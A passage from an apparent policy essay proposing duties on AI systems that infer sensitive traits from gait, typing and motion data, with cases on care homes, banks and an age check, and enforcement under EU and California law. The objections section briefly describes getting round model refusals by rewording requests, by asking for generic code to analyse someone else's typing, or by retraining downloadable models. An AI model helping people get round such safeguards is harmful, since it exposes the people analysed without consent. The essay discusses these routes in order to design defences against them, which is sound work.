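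A fall detector in a care home can report that someone has fallen without identifying them, so the duties allow it to protect both residents and visitors. Problems arise if the home also wants to track whether residents are becoming less steady, because the system then has to tell them apart.

Suppose 40 residents have enrolled and the system has a false match rate of 1%. A visitor has about a 33% chance of matching at least one resident ($1-0.99^{40}$, if the comparisons are independent). With 20 visitors a day, the system would add six or seven visitors' walks to residents' records each day, and a limp in one of them could be mistaken for a sign that the resident is declining. Giving wristbands to residents who want the monitoring would be more reliable and would leave visitors out.

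Some residents can't consent because of dementia, so someone with legal authority would have to decide for them. In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025), people involved in elder care put privacy ahead of personalized conversation, partly because they feared data breaches. Residents were generally willing to let a robot into their rooms but differed on how it should respect their privacy there. A single privacy setting for the whole building would ignore those differences.

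Under the duties, a bank may compare a customer's typing with their own template if the customer knowingly enrolled. It may not search for the typist among known fraudsters, because the fraudsters haven't enrolled. Scams in which the customer makes the payment are the hardest case, because detecting fear in someone's typing is an inference about emotion. The European Commission doesn't count fraud prevention as safety in its reading of the workplace ban. If the duties define safety the same way, the bank would need the customer's consent to make that inference.

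A Hungarian case suggests that such limits are realistic. In 2022 the country's data protection authority ordered Budapest Bank to stop analyzing emotions in voice recordings, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. A bank can still warn about a large payment to a new account without estimating how the customer feels. If fear turns out to be a much better warning sign, the bank could let customers opt in to emotion detection.

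A-GE checks a user's age from a few seconds of phone movement. It doesn't identify anyone and gives the website only the result. Whether it may infer age depends on who asked for the check. The website wants it, but a user who can choose between A-GE and an identity card effectively asks for the check by choosing A-GE. The choice also gives people whom A-GE misjudges another way to prove their age. A hidden version would break the duty, at least if age counts as a sensitive trait, which it should whenever someone uses it to decide what a person may see or buy.

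Gharib and colleagues deserve credit for testing what else the recordings reveal, such as sex and exact age. But they didn't test whether the recordings reveal illness or whether someone could link two recordings of the same person. Illness is the obvious thing to test next, because they suspect the age signal comes partly from physiological tremor, the slight shaking that everybody has. An outside team should run that test, since all three researchers work for the company that makes A-GE.

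The accuracy of the age check also depends on how the phone records. At age 16, the best of many settings averaged two four-second recordings and was right for 137 of 146 people (93.8%). A single six-second recording was right for 128 people (87.7%), nine fewer. The best accuracy was 91.6% at age 18 and 82.9% at age 21.

### Model, product or sensor

Developers can build a refusal into the model's behavior, the product's permissions or the sensor itself:

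| Place | What it stops | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The model's behavior | Requests with a recognizable purpose | Users reword the request or retrain a downloaded model |
| The product's permissions | Access to data that the task doesn't need | Whoever controls the settings can grant too much access |
| The sensor or chip | Raw readings reaching any app | It can't judge context, and some tasks need the readings |

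Only the model can take the context into account. It can help someone who wants to understand their own limp and refuse someone who wants to analyze an ex-partner's. But the model relies on what users tell it, and GPT-4o's refusals depended on how people phrased their requests.

If the manager's agent doesn't have permission to open the key timings, rewording the request won't help. Similarly, a robot's software could send its language model a description, such as that a person two meters away is reaching for a cup, without including the exact path of the hand. But the employer controls the logs and can change the agent's permissions. A company can also use a permission for a different purpose than the one people granted it for, as Texas alleges Arity did.

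A chip that reports only a result, such as "fall" or "no fall" in a fall detector, could offer the strongest protection, even against an attacker who has taken over every app on the device. Slowing the sensor down wouldn't be enough. Given five seconds of movement, A-GE was 89.0% accurate with 500 readings a second and at least 87.7% accurate at every slower rate, down to 60 readings a second.

A-GE also shows that phones can do such calculations locally. It took less than four milliseconds on a Google Pixel 3a, an older phone. But A-GE is ordinary software, so it can't stop another app from reading the same sensors. It also depends on nobody tampering with the readings, so a child who could replace them with an adult's recording would pass. Gharib and colleagues plan to protect the whole process and issue certificates that websites can verify. Neither these protections nor a secure chip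 would stop a child from handing the phone to someone older.

A chip that reports only a few events suits a device with a single job, but not a robot, which needs detailed readings to move safely. For most agents and robots, restricting permissions probably gives the most protection for the effort. Model refusals are still necessary when an agent has a good reason to hold the data.

### Objections to mandatory refusal

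Some people would miss an early diagnosis because they never thought to ask for one. The duties still allow screening for anyone who wants it and trials with volunteers. Asking people during setup whether they want screening would reach many who wouldn't look for a program themselves. For Parkinson's, a later diagnosis currently does limited medical harm because no treatment slows the disease. If one is developed, there will be a better case for asking people again or making the offer more prominent, though not for analyzing them without permission.

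Refusals are easy to bypass because models can write general-purpose code. A user can ask for a program that measures how much the gaps between timestamps vary, then run it on a colleague's typing. No model can reliably refuse such requests without also refusing ordinary statistics. The duty to refuse should apply when the purpose is clear from the request or the files, which would still stop some people and make the inference harder for others. A developer whose model refuses obvious cases shouldn't be liable for every program that somebody later misuses. Keeping keystroke timings out of logs would help more, because the program can't work without them.

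Downloadable models are a more serious problem, since users can remove the refusals. The European Commission explains that releasing a system as open source doesn't exempt it from the AI Act's bans. The workplace ban also binds employers even if the developer's terms already forbid the use, so they can't avoid it by downloading a model. Private individuals often can, because the Act's duties for users don't apply to purely personal activities. Someone who secretly analyzes a spouse's walk at home might break other laws, but a duty on AI developers would do little to stop them.

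A system may also be unable to avoid picking up sensitive traits from the data it needs to do its job. Recognition models already reveal people's sex, and data that improves recognition can make them reveal it more accurately. When Khan and colleagues added motion sensor data to one typing model, its equal error rate fell from 8.1% to 6.9%, but the accuracy of predicting sex from its embeddings rose from 62.7% to 65.5%. The methods for removing this information were as uneven for gait as for typing. With one gait model, HSIC cut the accuracy of predicting sex from 70.4% to 53.5% without making recognition worse, while PASS raised that accuracy to 72.8%.

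The rule should forbid systems from reporting, storing or acting on an inferred trait, not from containing any trace of it. Traces can't be removed reliably, so banning them would ban many useful systems. The European Commission takes a similar approach to software that looks for aggressive people at a stadium and unavoidably analyzes the security guards too. It places such software outside the workplace ban, but makes the operator responsible for ensuring the guards don't suffer for it.

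"Act on" has to include decisions that nobody sees, such as a robot speaking more slowly to people it judges to be old, but it shouldn't include a robot holding a cup longer because the person's hand is shaking. The setting also matters. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and similar systems, points out that the same image may be harmless in a warehouse but highly sensitive in a hospital room.

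Strict duties could favor large firms, which can afford lawyers and testing. A-GE's tests involved more than 600 people, which would be expensive for a small startup. The California Chamber of Commerce raised similar concerns about two other workplace AI laws signed on the same day as AB 1883, opposing them over compliance costs and possible penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

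Most of the proposed duties would cost companies less than testing for unintended inferences, because a company that doesn't build a burnout detector doesn't have to test one. Regulators could also publish shared tests for unintended inferences. Limits on sensor access worry competing app makers because a phone maker could block their apps from the raw readings while its own apps kept using them. Any such limit should apply to the phone maker's apps too.

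### Support and enforcement

The duties have parts that lawmakers already broadly accept and parts that remain in dispute:

| Duty | Broad support | In dispute | Possible enforcers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not identify people who haven't enrolled | Consent before a company uses biometrics to recognize someone | Searches by police; whether US biometric laws should cover gait and typing | Data protection authorities; US state attorneys general |
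| Do not infer sensitive traits | No emotion scores for employees | Illness, sex and age; customers' emotions | EU market surveillance authorities; California's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors |
| Do not help users do so | Safeguards against uses that the law already bans | General programming help; downloadable models | EU market surveillance authorities |
| Do not keep raw motion data | Deleting personal data that the task no longer needs | Mandatory limits in sensors or chips | Data protection authorities |

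Even the supported parts need penalties large enough to deter violations. The signed law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), sets a maximum penalty of $500 per violation. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg (2026) notes that penalties could add up if violations are counted per employee or per use. If an employer analyzed 200 workers once a day for 20 days, the maximum would be $100,000 counted per worker, or $2 million counted per analysis.

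In the EU, anyone with grounds to suspect a violation of the AI Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, even if the system didn't affect them personally. So a union or a researcher can complain when employees don't know that software is scoring them.

The rule on raw data is probably the easiest to check, since an inspector can look at what a device stores and sends. Templates of people who never enrolled also leave evidence in a database. Checking whether a model helps users analyze other people is harder. An inspector can try sample requests, but only the developer's records show what customers asked, and the European Commission says checks for misuse shouldn't turn into general monitoring of customers. Inspectors could start with sample requests and ask for customer records only after a specific complaint.
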